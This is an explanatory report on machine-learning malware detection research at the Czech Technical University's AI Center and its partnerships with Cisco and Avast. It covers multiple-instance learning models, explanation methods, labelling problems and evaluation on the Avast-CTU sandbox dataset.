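# Machine learning for cybersecurity at the Czech Technical University's AI Center, with Cisco and Avast

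## The research group, its partners and the detection problem

The Artificial Intelligence Center (AIC) is a research group at the Faculty of Electrical Engineering of the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU). Its researchers work on game theory, robotics, automated planning, machine learning, transport and cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, they build detectors, which are programs that learn from examples to label a file, a web request or a whole computer as malicious or clean. They did much of this work with the American network equipment maker Cisco and the Czech antivirus firm Avast. The companies provided money, jobs and amounts of data that a university could hardly collect by itself.

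The computer scientist Michal Pěchouček founded the Artificial Intelligence Center (AIC) in 2001, according to the center, or in 2000, according to his curriculum vitae, the Czech Technical University in Prague's *Michal Pěchouček* (2025). AIC has over 70 researchers on more than 30 projects. Czech, European and American agencies fund the work, as does industry. Its cybersecurity group, the Stratosphere Laboratory, was founded by Sebastián García in 2013 and studies malware (malicious software) largely through the network traffic it produces. Viliam Lisý leads a separate game theory group, and from 2013 to 2015 ran a project for the US Navy's research office on tuning intrusion detection against a rational adversary, according to the Artificial Intelligence Center's *Viliam Lisý*.

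### Why malware is hard to recognise

Scanners traditionally detect malware by comparing each new file with a list of signatures, which are fixed patterns that analysts extract from known malicious files. A signature may be a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's entire content, or a characteristic run of bytes. The method is fast and rarely flags a clean file, but it is easy to evade. Changing one byte gives the file a new hash. Encrypting the program also hides the run of bytes, because the original code reappears only in memory when the program runs. Malware authors can automate both steps and send every victim a different file. Signatures also come too late for the first victims, because an analyst needs a sample before writing one. Bošanský, Kouba and colleagues (2022) note in *Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset* that millions of new malicious programs appear every day, and they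 regard automated classification as inevitable at that volume.

A learned detector can use two kinds of evidence about a file. Static analysis examines the file without running it, using features such as a Windows program's header, its sections and the library functions it imports. This takes little computing time, but it becomes unreliable when the file is encrypted or when an attacker has altered a small part of a clean program. Behavioural analysis runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that logs the program's actions, such as the files it opens, the settings it changes in the Windows registry and the other processes it starts. Encryption gives much less protection against this method because the program has to decrypt itself before it can do anything. However, each sample occupies a machine for some minutes and produces a great deal of output. Bošanský and colleagues found that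 a few of their sandbox reports exceeded 800 megabytes.

The two methods can also work together. Some sandboxes capture the unpacked code from memory, and a traditional signature can then match that code.

Detectors that use machine learning still face the underlying difficulty that the data keep changing. Developers release new clean programs, and malware authors deliberately change their malware to evade what detectors have learned to catch. This change, called concept drift, makes old training data less useful. An expert can also take a long time to establish whether a doubtful file is malicious, so large collections contain mislabeled files, and a detector trained on them learns some of those mistakes.

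### What a false alarm costs

Three measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real infections that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of clean samples that the detector wrongly flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and it is the figure that matters most to the person who has to deal with the alarms. Unlike the other two, it depends on how common infection is. If *p* is the infected share of all computers, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

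precision = *r* × *p* / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

Suppose that 3,000 out of 3,000,000 computers are infected, so that *p* is 0.1%. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises 2,997 false alarms on the 2,997,000 clean computers. Even if it detects every infected computer, only about half of its alarms are correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the number of false alarms falls to about 300, and precision rises to 91%.

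| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision if recall is 100% | Precision if recall is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29,970 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2,997 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.01% | about 300 | 91% | 83% |

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless here because a program that never raised an alarm would be correct for 99.9% of these computers without protecting any of them.

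Most detectors produce a score, and their operators choose an operating point, the threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses some real infections. According to Bošanský and colleagues, the industry accepts this trade-off because many products use several layers of detectors, so a later layer can catch what an earlier one missed, whereas a false alarm from any layer reaches the user directly. They say a classifier needs a false-positive rate of about 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%.

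A rate that low is also hard to measure. A detector that meets the target will raise one false alarm per 10,000 clean samples on average, so raising none or three in a test of that size is weak evidence of its true rate. Measuring the rate with any confidence takes hundreds of thousands of clean samples, preferably recent ones from real users. Security companies routinely hold such data, which is a large part of why AIC's researchers worked with them.

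### Cognitive Security and Cisco

The first of these partners was Cognitive Security, a company Pěchouček helped start in 2009. It sold software that monitored network traffic for anomalies, meaning behaviour unusual for that network. The company had a joint research programme with CTU, and Cisco cited this long collaboration when it announced that it would buy the firm. The purchase closed on February 25, 2013, when Cognitive Security had 28 people, according to Cisco. Cisco said it bought the firm because mobile devices and cloud computing had made older defences insufficient against more targeted attacks. Pěchouček went with the firm and directed Cisco's research and development centre in Prague until 2016.

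In September of the same year, Cisco and CTU agreed on a five-year research programme, announced in the university's *Cisco and Czech Technical University Agree to Partner in Cybersecurity Research* (2013). It was worth nearly €500,000, or about €100,000 a year, which the university had to apply for with research proposals rather than receive as a lump sum. The first topics were machine learning, data analytics and game theory for security, together with cloud and mobile computing. Students could apply to spend a year with Cisco's engineers in the United States, and two had already gone. Pavel Ripka, then dean of the faculty, valued the agreement for the access it gave to a huge "real world laboratory". Pěchouček spoke for Cisco in the announcement, which identified him as both a Cisco director and a CTU professor.

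### The Avast laboratory

In February 2018, Avast staff and García's group at CTU started Aposemat, a project that exposes real household devices such as routers to attack and records what happens to them. They also uncovered Geost, a network of infected Android phones that criminals used to steal from Russian bank customers. On November 5, 2019, Avast and CTU announced the Avast AI and Cybersecurity Laboratory (AAICL), a permanent site for such work on the CTU campus, with García as director.

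Avast (2019) promised $1 million over five years, three full-time posts for senior researchers and places for up to ten doctoral students. The Czech Technical University in Prague was still recruiting for some of these positions when it reported the launch. For thirteen people over five years, that is about $15,000 per person per year, so the money was probably not the main attraction. Avast also offered threat data from over 400 million devices. Its chief executive, Ondřej Vlček, argued that AI for security needs both a lot of data and specialists who can analyse malware in detail. He presented the partnership as a way to bring Avast's data together with leading AI researchers. From the start, the laboratory aimed both to publish research and to improve Avast's malware detection engine.

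### People on both sides

The same few people were involved in all of these arrangements. Several worked for the university and a company at the same time, and some moved from Cisco to Avast within a few months of each other. The table is based on Pěchouček's curriculum vitae, biographies published by Avast and the affiliations listed in the researchers' papers.

| Researcher | At the university | With the companies |
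|---|---|---|
| Michal Pěchouček | Founder and head of AIC, professor | Co-founder of Cognitive Security; Cisco, 2013–2016; chief technology officer of Avast and its successor, 2019–2024 |
| Tomáš Pevný | Machine learning researcher at AIC | Worked closely with Cognitive Security; Avast from September 2019 |
| Viliam Lisý | Associate professor, head of the game theory group | Principal scientist at Avast |
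| Branislav Bošanský | Researcher at AIC | Avast, on papers from 2022 |
| Petr Somol | None at CTU; earlier at the Czech Academy of Sciences | Head of research at Cisco, in charge of the learning engine behind its Cognitive Threat Analytics; AI research director at Avast from February 2020 |
| Sebastián García | Founder of the Stratosphere Laboratory | Director of AAICL and holder of the Avast Chair |

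*Explaining Classifiers Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance Data* (Pevný, Lisý and colleagues, 2022) lists Avast as an affiliation for all five authors and AIC as well for four of them. The paper is part of a line of work on multiple-instance learning, in which a program learns from labels on groups of items rather than on individual items.

The partnership gave both sides opportunities they could not easily have had alone. The university's researchers could test their methods on current attacks against real users, and their students had a path to well-paid work. The companies could recruit people who already knew their problems, and could put new methods into products soon after publication or even before it.

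The drawbacks mostly affect readers of the research. If a paper gives a false-positive rate for the traffic of Cisco's customers, outsiders cannot repeat the test, check the labels for errors or try a rival method on the same data. Reviewers can judge whether an experiment was sensibly designed, but they have to take the numbers on trust. An author employed by Avast who evaluates a method for Avast's product also has an interest in the outcome. A result on public data therefore deserves more weight than a similar one on private data, although none of this is evidence that any particular result is wrong, and the authors state their affiliations openly.

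AIC's researchers have published some data of their own. The Stratosphere Laboratory's collections of network traffic, including CTU-13 and IoT-23, are free to use, and Bošanský and colleagues released a large set of sandbox reports on malware. CTU's machines ran the malware samples, but the labels came from Avast's internal records, so this dataset still depends partly on the company.

### After the merger

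Avast merged with the American company NortonLifeLock in 2022, and the combined firm became Gen Digital (Sedlák, *Bývalý Avast čelil pokusu o podvod. Útočníci se vydávali za manažery*). Gen later moved Avast's research blog to its own site, as Avast announced in *Out with the Old, In with the Bold*. Pěchouček stayed on as chief technology officer until 2024, when AAICL's five years of funding were due to end.

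No available source shows what happened to the laboratory after that. The Artificial Intelligence Center's website describes it in the present tense and mentions neither a renewal nor an end. But the description is undated and repeats the 2019 announcement almost word for word, including the figure of 400 million devices, so it may be old. The center's staff profile, *Sebastián García*, also lists García as director of the joint laboratory. Neither page is good evidence that Gen still pays for research or shares data.

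The university's leadership wants more such ties. Pěchouček became rector of CTU in February 2026. Mareš (2026), in *Zakladatelé místo zaměstnanců. Pěchouček mění ČVUT ve startupovou líheň*, contrasts his course with a long-standing fear among Czech academics that business would gain too much influence over universities. Hronová (2026), in *Průša, Kijonková, Vlček a další. Pěchouček ulovil byznysové špičky*, reports that Pěchouček has also set up an industry council, which includes Vlček, to remove obstacles to cooperation.

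AIC has also continued its own security research. The Czech Technical University in Prague's *doc. Ing. Tomáš Pevný, Ph.D* lists a 2026 paper by Pevný and two colleagues on a method for measuring the distance between records in nested formats such as JSON. The Stratosphere Laboratory has released NetSecGame, a simulated network in which AI agents practise attack and defence. García and the doctoral student Muris Sladić built Decor, which uses AI to deceive and delay intruders while defenders watch. Novinky.cz's *V Česku vyvinuli kyberpast na hackery vylepšenou o AI* covered Decor in the summer of 2026. The Department of Computer Science, CTU FEE, reported that a CTU team came second among the defenders in Amazon's Nova AI Challenge in 2025 and won $100,000 for the security of its model. The group also takes part in DNS4EU, a European service for looking up internet addresses, and teaches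 a free public course in security.

The largest new project is the Czech AI Factory, worth one billion crowns, at the IT4Innovations supercomputing centre in Ostrava. It offers computing power to companies, researchers and public bodies, and the Artificial Intelligence Center (AIC) contributes expertise in cybersecurity and public administration. One of Lisý's examples of what clients might build is a detector of fraudulent messages efficient enough to run on a mobile phone. The factory is also meant to provide a secure place to label data and train detection models. AIC has not announced an accompanying supply of threat data comparable to what Avast offered in 2019.

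## Building a detector from traffic logs and malware reports

### Labelling the computer instead of the request

The builders of a detector must decide what to label before training it. Individual web requests are often ambiguous, though they are the obvious unit to label. A request to google.com may come from a user's search or from malware checking whether the computer is online, and even an experienced analyst can rarely tell which. Even access to the computer does not always help, because a malicious browser plug-in sends its requests through the browser, a legitimate program.

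Pevný and Somol (2017), in *Discriminative models for multi-instance problems with tree-structure*, avoided the problem by labelling whole computers. They divided the traffic into five-minute windows and counted a computer as infected in a window if it made at least one request that Cisco's existing system linked to malware. Such labels are easier to produce, and they let a detector use evidence that no single request contains. For example, many visits to an advertising server may be a sign of adware, which earns money by loading advertisements, even though one visit means little.

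Most learning algorithms require every example to be a list of numbers of the same length, but a computer may make anything from dozens to millions of connections. In multiple-instance learning (MIL), each example is a labelled group of any size, called a bag, and the items in it are called instances. Pevný and Somol treated a computer's traffic as a bag and each request as an instance, which they described with 36 numbers, such as the length of the address and the frequency of vowels in it. They took nothing from the server's name, so the detector could not memorise a list of bad servers.

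In the original version of MIL, from 1997, every instance has a hidden label, and a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is. This rule suits malware that contacts a server no clean computer would contact, but not adware that visits only legitimate servers too often, since none of its requests is malicious in itself. Pevný and Somol adopted a more general view, in which a bag is a sample from a probability distribution. Each computer has its own distribution of requests, and the detector learns how the distributions of infected computers differ from those of clean ones. The original rule is then a special case, in which infected computers make some kind of request that clean ones never make.

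### The model and its training

The model consists of two neural networks with a pooling step between them. For a bag of *n* instances *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the score with mean pooling is

*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *ψ*( (*φ*(*x*₁) + … + *φ*(*x*ₙ)) / *n* ).

The first network, *φ*, turns each instance into a vector, called an embedding. Pooling merges these vectors, however many there are, into a single vector of the same length. The second network, *ψ*, turns the merged vector into a score.

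Both networks can learn from the computer's label alone. A small change in any weight of *φ* changes the pooled vector, and therefore the score, by an amount that can be calculated. Training starts from the error in the score and works backwards through *ψ*, the pooling step and *φ*, adjusting every weight slightly. Mean pooling divides the correction equally among the *n* requests. Earlier methods often fixed the embedding before training the classifier, so they could not use the classifier's errors to improve the embedding.

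The choice of pooling function determines which differences between bags are easy to see. Suppose that *φ* gives a single number for each request:

| Outputs of the first network | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| one 6 and eleven 0s | 0.5 | 6 |

The first two bags have the same mean but different maximums, because one contains a single striking request and the other contains three mildly unusual ones. The maximum also stays at 6 when ordinary traffic surrounds the striking request, while the mean falls to 0.5. But the maximum can't be used to distinguish one suspicious visit from a hundred, which is the difference that reveals adware.

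Pevný and Somol tried both functions. Maximum pooling made training about six times faster, because each neuron passes its correction back to only one request per server. But the simpler networks with maximum pooling did much better on the training data than on later data. Pevný and Somol suspected that these networks had learned patterns specific to known malware, like signatures. *Nested Multiple Instance Learning in Modelling of HTTP network traffic* (Pevný and Dědič, 2020) describes a later model that joins the mean and the maximum, which doubles the pooled vector from 80 numbers to 160.

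There are also functions between the two. Mill.jl's *Bag aggregation*, a page in the manual of the group's software library, includes one with an adjustable parameter *r*:

(1/*r*) × log( (exp(*r* *x*₁) + … + exp(*r* *x*ₙ)) / *n* ).

For the bag {0, 0, 6} it gives about 2.4 at *r* = 0.1, 4.9 at *r* = 1 and 5.9 at *r* = 10, moving from near the mean of 2 towards the maximum of 6. Training can set *r* along with the other weights. The mean and maximum don't show how many items a bag holds, since {2} and {2, 2, 2} give the same results, so by default the library appends the logarithm of one plus the bag's size.

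### Bags inside bags

A computer's requests can be grouped by the server they go to. Pevný and Somol used this structure by stacking two MIL models, an approach called hierarchical multiple-instance learning (HMIL). The first pooling step merges all requests to one server into a vector for that server. The second merges the server vectors into a vector for the computer, which a final network classifies.

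The network learns to separate types of server without being given a list of them, because separating them helps it predict the labels of computers. It learns only distinctions that help with this prediction, so two types of server that infected and clean computers contact at the same rate may end up with the same vector.

Pooling early also reduces computation. An older neural design for MIL pooled only at the end, so every layer had to process every request. In the stacked model, later layers process one vector per server, about a sixth as many as there are requests, and the last layers process only one per computer. A hundred training steps took about 5 seconds instead of 1,100. Pevný and Somol attribute this 220-fold speedup to early pooling, but the sixfold reduction alone cannot account for it, and they do not break down the rest.

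Pevný and Dědič eliminated the 36 hand-chosen numbers by extending the hierarchy down into the text of each web address. In the invented address `shop.example/cart/view?id=17&lang=cs`, the server name is a bag of the tokens "shop" and "example", the path is a bag of "cart" and "view", and the query is a bag of two key-value pairs. The model pools each of the three bags and joins the results into one vector for the address. It then proceeds as before, from addresses to servers and from servers to the computer.

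At the lowest level, the program counts the three-character sequences in each token, such as "vie" and "iew" in "view". There are over 16 million possible sequences of three bytes, so the program numbers them, divides each number by 2,053 and uses the remainder to choose one of 2,053 counters. Different sequences sometimes share a counter, but every token, whatever its length, becomes a list of 2,053 numbers. The final layer has 16 outputs, one for clean computers and 15 for types of infection.

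### From a JSON file to a network

The same construction works for any data made of nested lists and named fields, including sandbox reports in JSON. *Mill.jl and JsonGrinder.jl* (Mandlík, Račinský and colleagues, 2021) presents two free libraries that automate it. JsonGrinder.jl infers a schema from a collection of files. The schema describes which fields occur and what type of data each holds. JsonGrinder.jl then suggests how to convert the values into numbers. Mill.jl builds a network whose structure follows the schema, and the user trains it like any other.

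Consider a short invented report on a suspicious program:

```
{ "file_size": 48128,
  "processes": [
    { "name": "setup.exe",
      "files_written": ["a.tmp", "b.tmp"],
      "registry_keys": ["Run"] },
    { "name": "cmd.exe",
      "files_written": [] } ] }
```

Suppose that every small network in the model outputs five numbers. The calculation starts with the innermost values and works outwards:

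1. One network embeds "a.tmp" and "b.tmp" separately. Pooling gives five means, five maxima and the size of the bag, 11 numbers in all, which another network reduces to five.
2. The registry keys pass through networks of their own in the same way. The process name also becomes five numbers.
3. A process is a set of named fields, so the model joins their vectors in a fixed order instead of pooling them. That makes 15 numbers, which a further network reduces to five.
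4. The two processes form a bag, which the model pools and reduces to five numbers. It joins these to the embedding of the file size, and a final network classifies the whole report.

The second process wrote no files and has no field for registry keys. The model fills both gaps with a default vector learned in training. It applies the same networks to every process, so it has the same number of weights whether a report contains two processes or 5,000.

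Mandlík and colleagues tested the libraries on three public datasets, first with default settings and then after tuning:

| Dataset | Default accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device ID (type of device on a network) | 93.2% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| EMBER (static data on Windows programs) | 94.8% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Mutagenesis (molecules that cause mutations) | 88.6% | 93.2% | 91.2% |

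The competing figures come from other publications, so small differences mean little. The defaults did worse than the competing methods every time, and tuning reduced the error rate on EMBER from 5.2% to 0.4%. So although the libraries automate the design of the network, a good detector still takes expert work. An outside comparison, *A Framework for End-to-End Learning on Semantic Tree-Structured Data* (2020), found an early version of JsonGrinder usable only on data with a fixed schema. Mandlík and colleagues say their framework can process files that break the schema, but needs a consistent schema to generalise to new files.

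### What the approximation theorem guarantees

A classical theorem states that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function of a fixed number of inputs as closely as desired. Pevný and Kovařík (2019), in *Approximation capability of neural networks on spaces of probability measures*, proved an equivalent theorem for bags. Let *F* be a continuous function that assigns a number to every probability distribution over a closed and bounded set of inputs. Then for any error *ε* > 0, some network of the form *f* above, with mean pooling, differs from *F* by less than *ε* on every distribution.

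The proof uses the fact that if two distributions differ, some continuous function has a different average under each. The first network can approximate that function. For example, the bags {0, 0, 6} and {2, 2, 2} have the same mean, but the means of their squares are 12 and 4, so a first network that squares its input gives them different averages. The second network then combines such averages into *F*. Repeating the argument for bags of bags and for combinations of fields extends the result to any fixed tree-shaped schema.

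The theorem shows that mean pooling does not in principle rule out any continuous solution. It does not establish how many neurons the network needs, whether training will find the right weights, or how well the detector will do on new malware. Continuity is also a restriction. If one request in *n* is malicious, the distribution approaches that of a clean computer as *n* grows, so a continuous function has to approach the clean score too. The original MIL rule labels the computer infected if it makes a single bad request, however large *n* is. Pevný and Kovařík extend their result to discontinuous functions, but the approximation may then fail on a small fraction of cases. These limits are one reason to use the maximum alongside the mean in practice, and Mill.jl's manual advises combining pooling functions.

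### Other ways to build the detector

The usual alternative in industry is to have experts choose the features and then train a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. Pevný and Dědič reimplemented an earlier set of 398 features for web addresses, including their length, share of digits and number of directories. A random forest is robust and benefits from expert knowledge, but this one judged each address separately, needed labels for individual addresses, and raised far more false alarms when the researchers counted them per computer. It was also slower, taking 146 seconds, including feature extraction, to classify the traffic of 1,000 infected computers. The nested model took 7 seconds on the same type of machine.

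Stiborek, Pevný and Rehák had already used a method halfway between the two for sandbox reports in *Multiple Instance Learning for Malware Classification* (2017). They treated a program as a bag of the resources it touched: files, registry keys, network servers and mutexes, which are named locks that malware uses to avoid infecting a machine twice. Malware authors randomise these names, so the researchers grouped similar names into clusters. For example, two temporary folders with different random names could fall into the same cluster. The researchers then represented each program as a list of ones and zeros recording which clusters it had touched, and used a random forest to classify the list.

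The similarity measure has to reflect what the names mean. A shortcut in the Windows Startup folder runs whenever the computer starts, while one in the Accessories folder only appears in a menu, yet their full paths are nearly identical as text. Stiborek and colleagues compared paths folder by folder and gave extra weight to folders with a special role in Windows. Under their measure, two such shortcuts had a similarity of 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1.

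The method compressed over 7 million distinct names into about 40,000 clusters. On 110,140 programs collected after the training period, it caught 95.4% of malware and wrongly flagged 6.7% of clean programs. The better of two earlier methods caught 93.4% and flagged 8.1%. The new method's false-positive rate was still hundreds of times the 0.01% that Bošanský and colleagues consider necessary. Many of the false alarms came from legitimate tools, such as TeamViewer, that install themselves in system folders without asking the user. The representation also discards structure, since it records that a program touched two files but not which process touched them. Because the clusters are fixed before the forest is trained, the forest's errors cannot be used to improve them.

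Researchers with ties to Cisco have built MIL models from decision trees instead of neural networks. In *Explainable Multiple Instance Learning with Instance Selection Randomized Trees*, Komárek, Brabec and Somol (2021) note that labels for whole bags are convenient in training, but an analyst who receives an alarm needs to know which instances caused it. Their trees learn from bag labels and identify the responsible instances, and they outperformed earlier methods on a large network security dataset. A CTU thesis, *Learning models on data of difficult structure with applications to cybersecurity*, combines these trees with JSON2bag, a tool that turns JSON files into MIL problems. The thesis reports better results than earlier methods on public benchmarks without careful tuning, and describes five uses in security.

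### Explaining a verdict

The neural models need a separate procedure to justify an alarm. To find evidence for one, Pevný and Somol examined the layer just before the first pooling step, where each neuron responds to individual requests, and looked up the requests that produced the highest outputs. They found connections to bare numerical addresses, machine-generated server names, long addresses with data hidden in them and a download of an infected copy of the 7-Zip program. They call these neurons learned indicators of compromise, after the analysts' term for traces of an infection. A high output from one neuron is weak evidence alone, but an analyst can label the neurons once and use the labels to describe later alarms.

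To explain an alarm, Pevný and Somol's program removes servers from the computer's traffic one at a time. At each step, it tries removing each remaining server and keeps the removal that lowers the score most, stopping when the computer is classified as clean. The removed servers are the explanation. With 20 servers, this greedy search evaluates at most 210 of the more than one million possible subsets, so it may miss the smallest explanation.

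In the one example Pevný and Somol published, the list began with a podcast site that they later learned attackers had hacked to spread malware. It also included YouTube and Wikimedia servers. They point out that known malware samples had communicated with these servers too, but this is weak support for listing them, because malware contacts popular sites for the same reasons it contacts google.com.

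In 2022, Pevný and colleagues looked for the smallest part of a report that the classifier would still place in the same class if given nothing else. Their method first ranks the report's branches by importance. One ranking uses Banzhaf values, a measure from game theory. To estimate them, the method scores many random selections of branches and compares the average score with and without each branch. It then adds branches in order of rank until the score passes a threshold, and tries to remove each one. It does this one level at a time, so it can discard a large branch without examining its contents.

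The researchers first hid known patterns in artificial records, where the ideal explanation contains only the pattern. With Banzhaf values, the level-by-level method included 0.09 unnecessary values on average and took 0.05 seconds. GNN Explainer, an existing method for graph-shaped data, included 2.39 after tuning and took about a second. Adding the removal step to GNN Explainer cut this excess to 0.10, so most of the difference in quality came from that step, but the difference in speed remained.

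They then explained verdicts on 60 real sandbox reports, which averaged 99,000 nodes:

| Method | Time | Values in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GNN Explainer, tuned | 413 s | 70.2 |
| Level by level, ranked by gradient | 38 s | 1.6 |
| Level by level, ranked by Banzhaf values | 101 s | 1.3 |
| Level by level, greedy search | 500 s | 1.2 |

Many of the short explanations consisted only of the time at which the sandbox had started. The malware and the clean programs in this public collection came from different periods, and the classifier had learned to tell them apart by date. Measuring accuracy on the same collection would not have revealed this serious flaw. The researchers normalised the time fields and retrained the classifier. A minimal explanation is still incomplete, because other parts of the report might also have been sufficient for the verdict, and it does not show what would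 have changed the verdict.

### Does malware only add traffic?

Explaining an alarm by deleting servers assumes that malware adds requests and never suppresses any. Pevný and Dědič acknowledge that malware may disable an antivirus program, which then stops fetching updates, but they argue that missing updates are not a sign of infection because some users have no antivirus program. They also suggest that malware would risk discovery if it interfered with a user's own requests.

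The reply is reasonable for a mixed population of computers, but less so for a company that installs the same antivirus program on every machine. There, a missing update could be informative, and deletion could not reveal it. Suppressed traffic also shifts the mean. If one server out of ten has an output of 6 and the rest have 0, the mean is 0.6. Blocking five of the ordinary servers raises it to 1.2, although the malicious traffic has not changed. The classifier can learn from such a shift, so the assumption limits the explanations more than the detection. Pevný and Dědič argued for the assumption but did not measure how often it fails.

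### What the model leaves out

The traffic models ignore the order and timing of requests within a window, so a program that contacts its controller exactly once a minute looks the same as one that makes the same requests in a single burst. The models also treat servers as independent, although one web page often loads material from many others. Pevný and Dědič accepted the first simplification partly to avoid the problems of training neural networks that process sequences, and the second because it is hard to tell which page triggered a request. Their model also needs full web addresses, which encryption increasingly hides from the network, so the data may have to come from software on the computer itself.

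JsonGrinder.jl turns ordered JSON lists into unordered bags, so it loses the order of a program's actions in a sandbox report. Reading a file and then deleting it looks the same as the reverse. Mandlík and colleagues tried networks that take order into account and found that the gains never justified the extra computation. They report no figures for those trials, and the result could differ for malware whose actions are suspicious only as a sequence.

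## Testing a detector on malware it has not seen

Researchers test a detector by training it on some samples and then comparing its classifications of other samples with their known labels. The score predicts how the detector will perform in use only if the test samples differ from the training samples as much as future malware will. A careful test has five steps, and each can fail in a way that makes the score misleading.

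| Step | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain labels | The labels miss infections or repeat one vendor's mistakes | Analysts find real infections among the "false alarms" |
| Remove fields that give the answer away | A field records the verdict, or the way someone collected the sample | Explanations of verdicts point to a date or a memory address |
| Split the data by date | The training set contains near copies of the test samples | Accuracy falls when a date split replaces a random one |
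| Hold out whole threats | The same servers or malware families occur on both sides of the date | Accuracy falls when the training set omits them |
| Measure where a person must act | One noisy infected computer hides false alarms on many clean ones | Precision per computer is far below precision per request |

### Where the labels come from

AIC's researchers ran two large trials on Cisco's data, using labels from Cisco's systems. Pevný and Somol were certain that the labels in the first trial were far from perfect, and expected many infected computers to be marked clean. For the second trial, Pevný and Dědič used an internal blacklist of server names and address patterns. Senior security staff maintained the blacklist, which rarely flagged legitimate connections but could miss malicious ones.

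Infections that the blacklist misses make a good detector look worse than it is. Suppose a detector raises 4,000 correct alarms, but 1,000 of them are on computers whose infections the blacklist missed. Its measured precision would be 75% instead of 100%. A detector that only reproduced the blacklist would get a perfect score, but it would be of no use to anyone who already had the blacklist.

The usual alternative is VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. Pevný and Dědič decided against it because of its false positives, its query limits and the difficulty of turning conflicting results into one label. In *HIGRAPH* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of about 500,000 Android apps, an app is labelled malicious if at least 15 engines flagged it and clean if none did. This rule leaves out apps with 1 to 14 detections, which are the doubtful cases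 that a detector in use would have to classify. Engine results also keep changing for about a year after an app is collected, so labels for recent apps are less stable. For family names, *ClarAVy* (2025) introduced a tool that combines the names given by several products and attaches a confidence score to the result.

Labelling files by their source avoids antivirus errors, but it can make differences between sources look like differences between malware and clean programs. For *What Malware Actually Does* (2026), researchers took all their malware from the sharing site MalwareBazaar and their clean programs from four other sources, and they acknowledge that this may explain some of the differences they found. They also discarded programs that did too little in the sandbox, including any that had evaded it. This left 26% of the malware and 60% of the clean programs, so some of the malware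 that is hardest to detect was left out of the test. In *Malware Clustering in the Wild*, a survey of methods for grouping malware, Raguvir S, Li and colleagues (2026) found that very few studies consider label noise or change over time.

### The Avast-CTU dataset

The Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset, which Bošanský and colleagues released in 2022, lets outsiders examine the second and third steps. It contains sandbox reports on 48,976 malicious programs from ten families (groups of malware that share code). Most of the programs first appeared between 2017 and 2019. CTU ran them in July and August 2021 on virtual machines disguised as ordinary Windows 7 computers, with Spotify, some documents and a saved password. By then some of the malware's control servers had probably disappeared, so the reports may show less activity than the malware would have produced on its original victims' computers.

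The full reports include matches with YARA rules, which are signatures written by analysts. A match can reveal the malware's family, which a classifier could simply copy. Bošanský and colleagues therefore also provided reduced reports, which contain only a summary of the program's behaviour and its static properties.

The classifier that learned the sandbox's starting time showed that removing the obvious fields may not be enough. A CTU thesis, *Analyzing the execution of malware in a sandbox*, tested this more directly by training HMIL models to predict which of twelve sandbox signatures a program would trigger. Each signature is a piece of Python code, so its true cause can be looked up. Nine models had a balanced accuracy above 90%, but some of the accurate ones relied on features other than the true cause.

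For their own test, Bošanský and colleagues trained on the 37,512 samples from before August 1, 2019 and tested on the 11,464 later ones. They compared a model that read the whole reduced report with one that read only the static part:

| | Behavioural and static data | Static data only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in training | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Accuracy on later samples | 94.5% | about 63% |
| Later Emotet samples recognised | 86.5% | 2.35% |
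| Later Qakbot samples recognised | 99.2% | 35.6% |
| Later Swisyn samples recognised | 99.9% | 99.7% |

With a random split instead, the static model scored well above 95%.

The static model misclassified 57% of the later Emotet samples as Trickbot and 29% as Lokibot, and it misclassified 54% of the Qakbot samples as Emotet. Bošanský and colleagues conclude that the static characteristics of Emotet and Qakbot had changed, but do not identify which ones. A new packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program, could change these characteristics without changing the malware's behaviour. A random split hides the problem because it puts some samples of each new version into the training set.

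The published percentages imply that about 3,500 of the test samples were Emotet, so this family alone accounts for roughly three-quarters of the static model's errors. A different date or choice of families could have produced a much smaller fall.

The dataset also has no clean files, so it cannot be used to calculate a false-positive rate. Both models sort malware into ten families, and a detector that mistook Emotet for Trickbot would still have flagged the file as malicious. The 94.5% and the 63% therefore measure how well the models identify families, not how much malware they would detect.

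The scores should be interpreted carefully, even as a measure of how well the model names malware families. The full model recognised 95.8% of the Zeus samples, but only about a third of the files it labelled Zeus were Zeus. It mislabelled 7.3% of the Emotet samples as Zeus, which produced many false Zeus labels because Emotet was a far larger family. Its perfect score on Adload appears to be based on only five samples.

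### Newer models on the same data

Those results are now a historical baseline. They came from a model with default settings and only 200 training steps, so beating them does not prove that another method is better than HMIL.

*Nebula* (2023) tested a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It used the dataset only to identify malware families, because the dataset has no clean files. In *BEACON*, Perera and Jiang (2025) converted the reports into vectors with a Google language model and classified them with another network. They report an accuracy of 98.5%, compared with 94.5% for HMIL. They also report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for each family. With the ten families weighted equally, these average 0.98 for BEACON, 0.90 for HMIL and 0.84 for Nebula.

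Perera and Jiang describe using the same date split, but their figures do not fit it. They report a recall of 96.2% on Adload, which is impossible with only five Adload samples in the test set. Their average recall over the ten families matches their reported accuracy of 98.5% when weighted by family sizes in the whole dataset, but is 98.9% when weighted by sizes after August 2019. The test may therefore have used a random split, on which even the static HMIL model did well. BEACON's advantage over HMIL is uncertain until someone repeats the test.

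Qu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences*, added 44,067 clean programs from download sites and split the data at May 2019. Their best model had an F1 score of about 99%, but they found that models often relied on memory addresses and handles (temporary numbers Windows assigns to open resources), both of which change between runs. They say they ran the added programs in the same sandbox environment, but if the machines differed from those used for CTU's malware, the addresses could reveal which machine had produced a report. Their malware family counts also differ from the original ones without explanation. For example, they list 96 Lokibot samples instead of 4,191.

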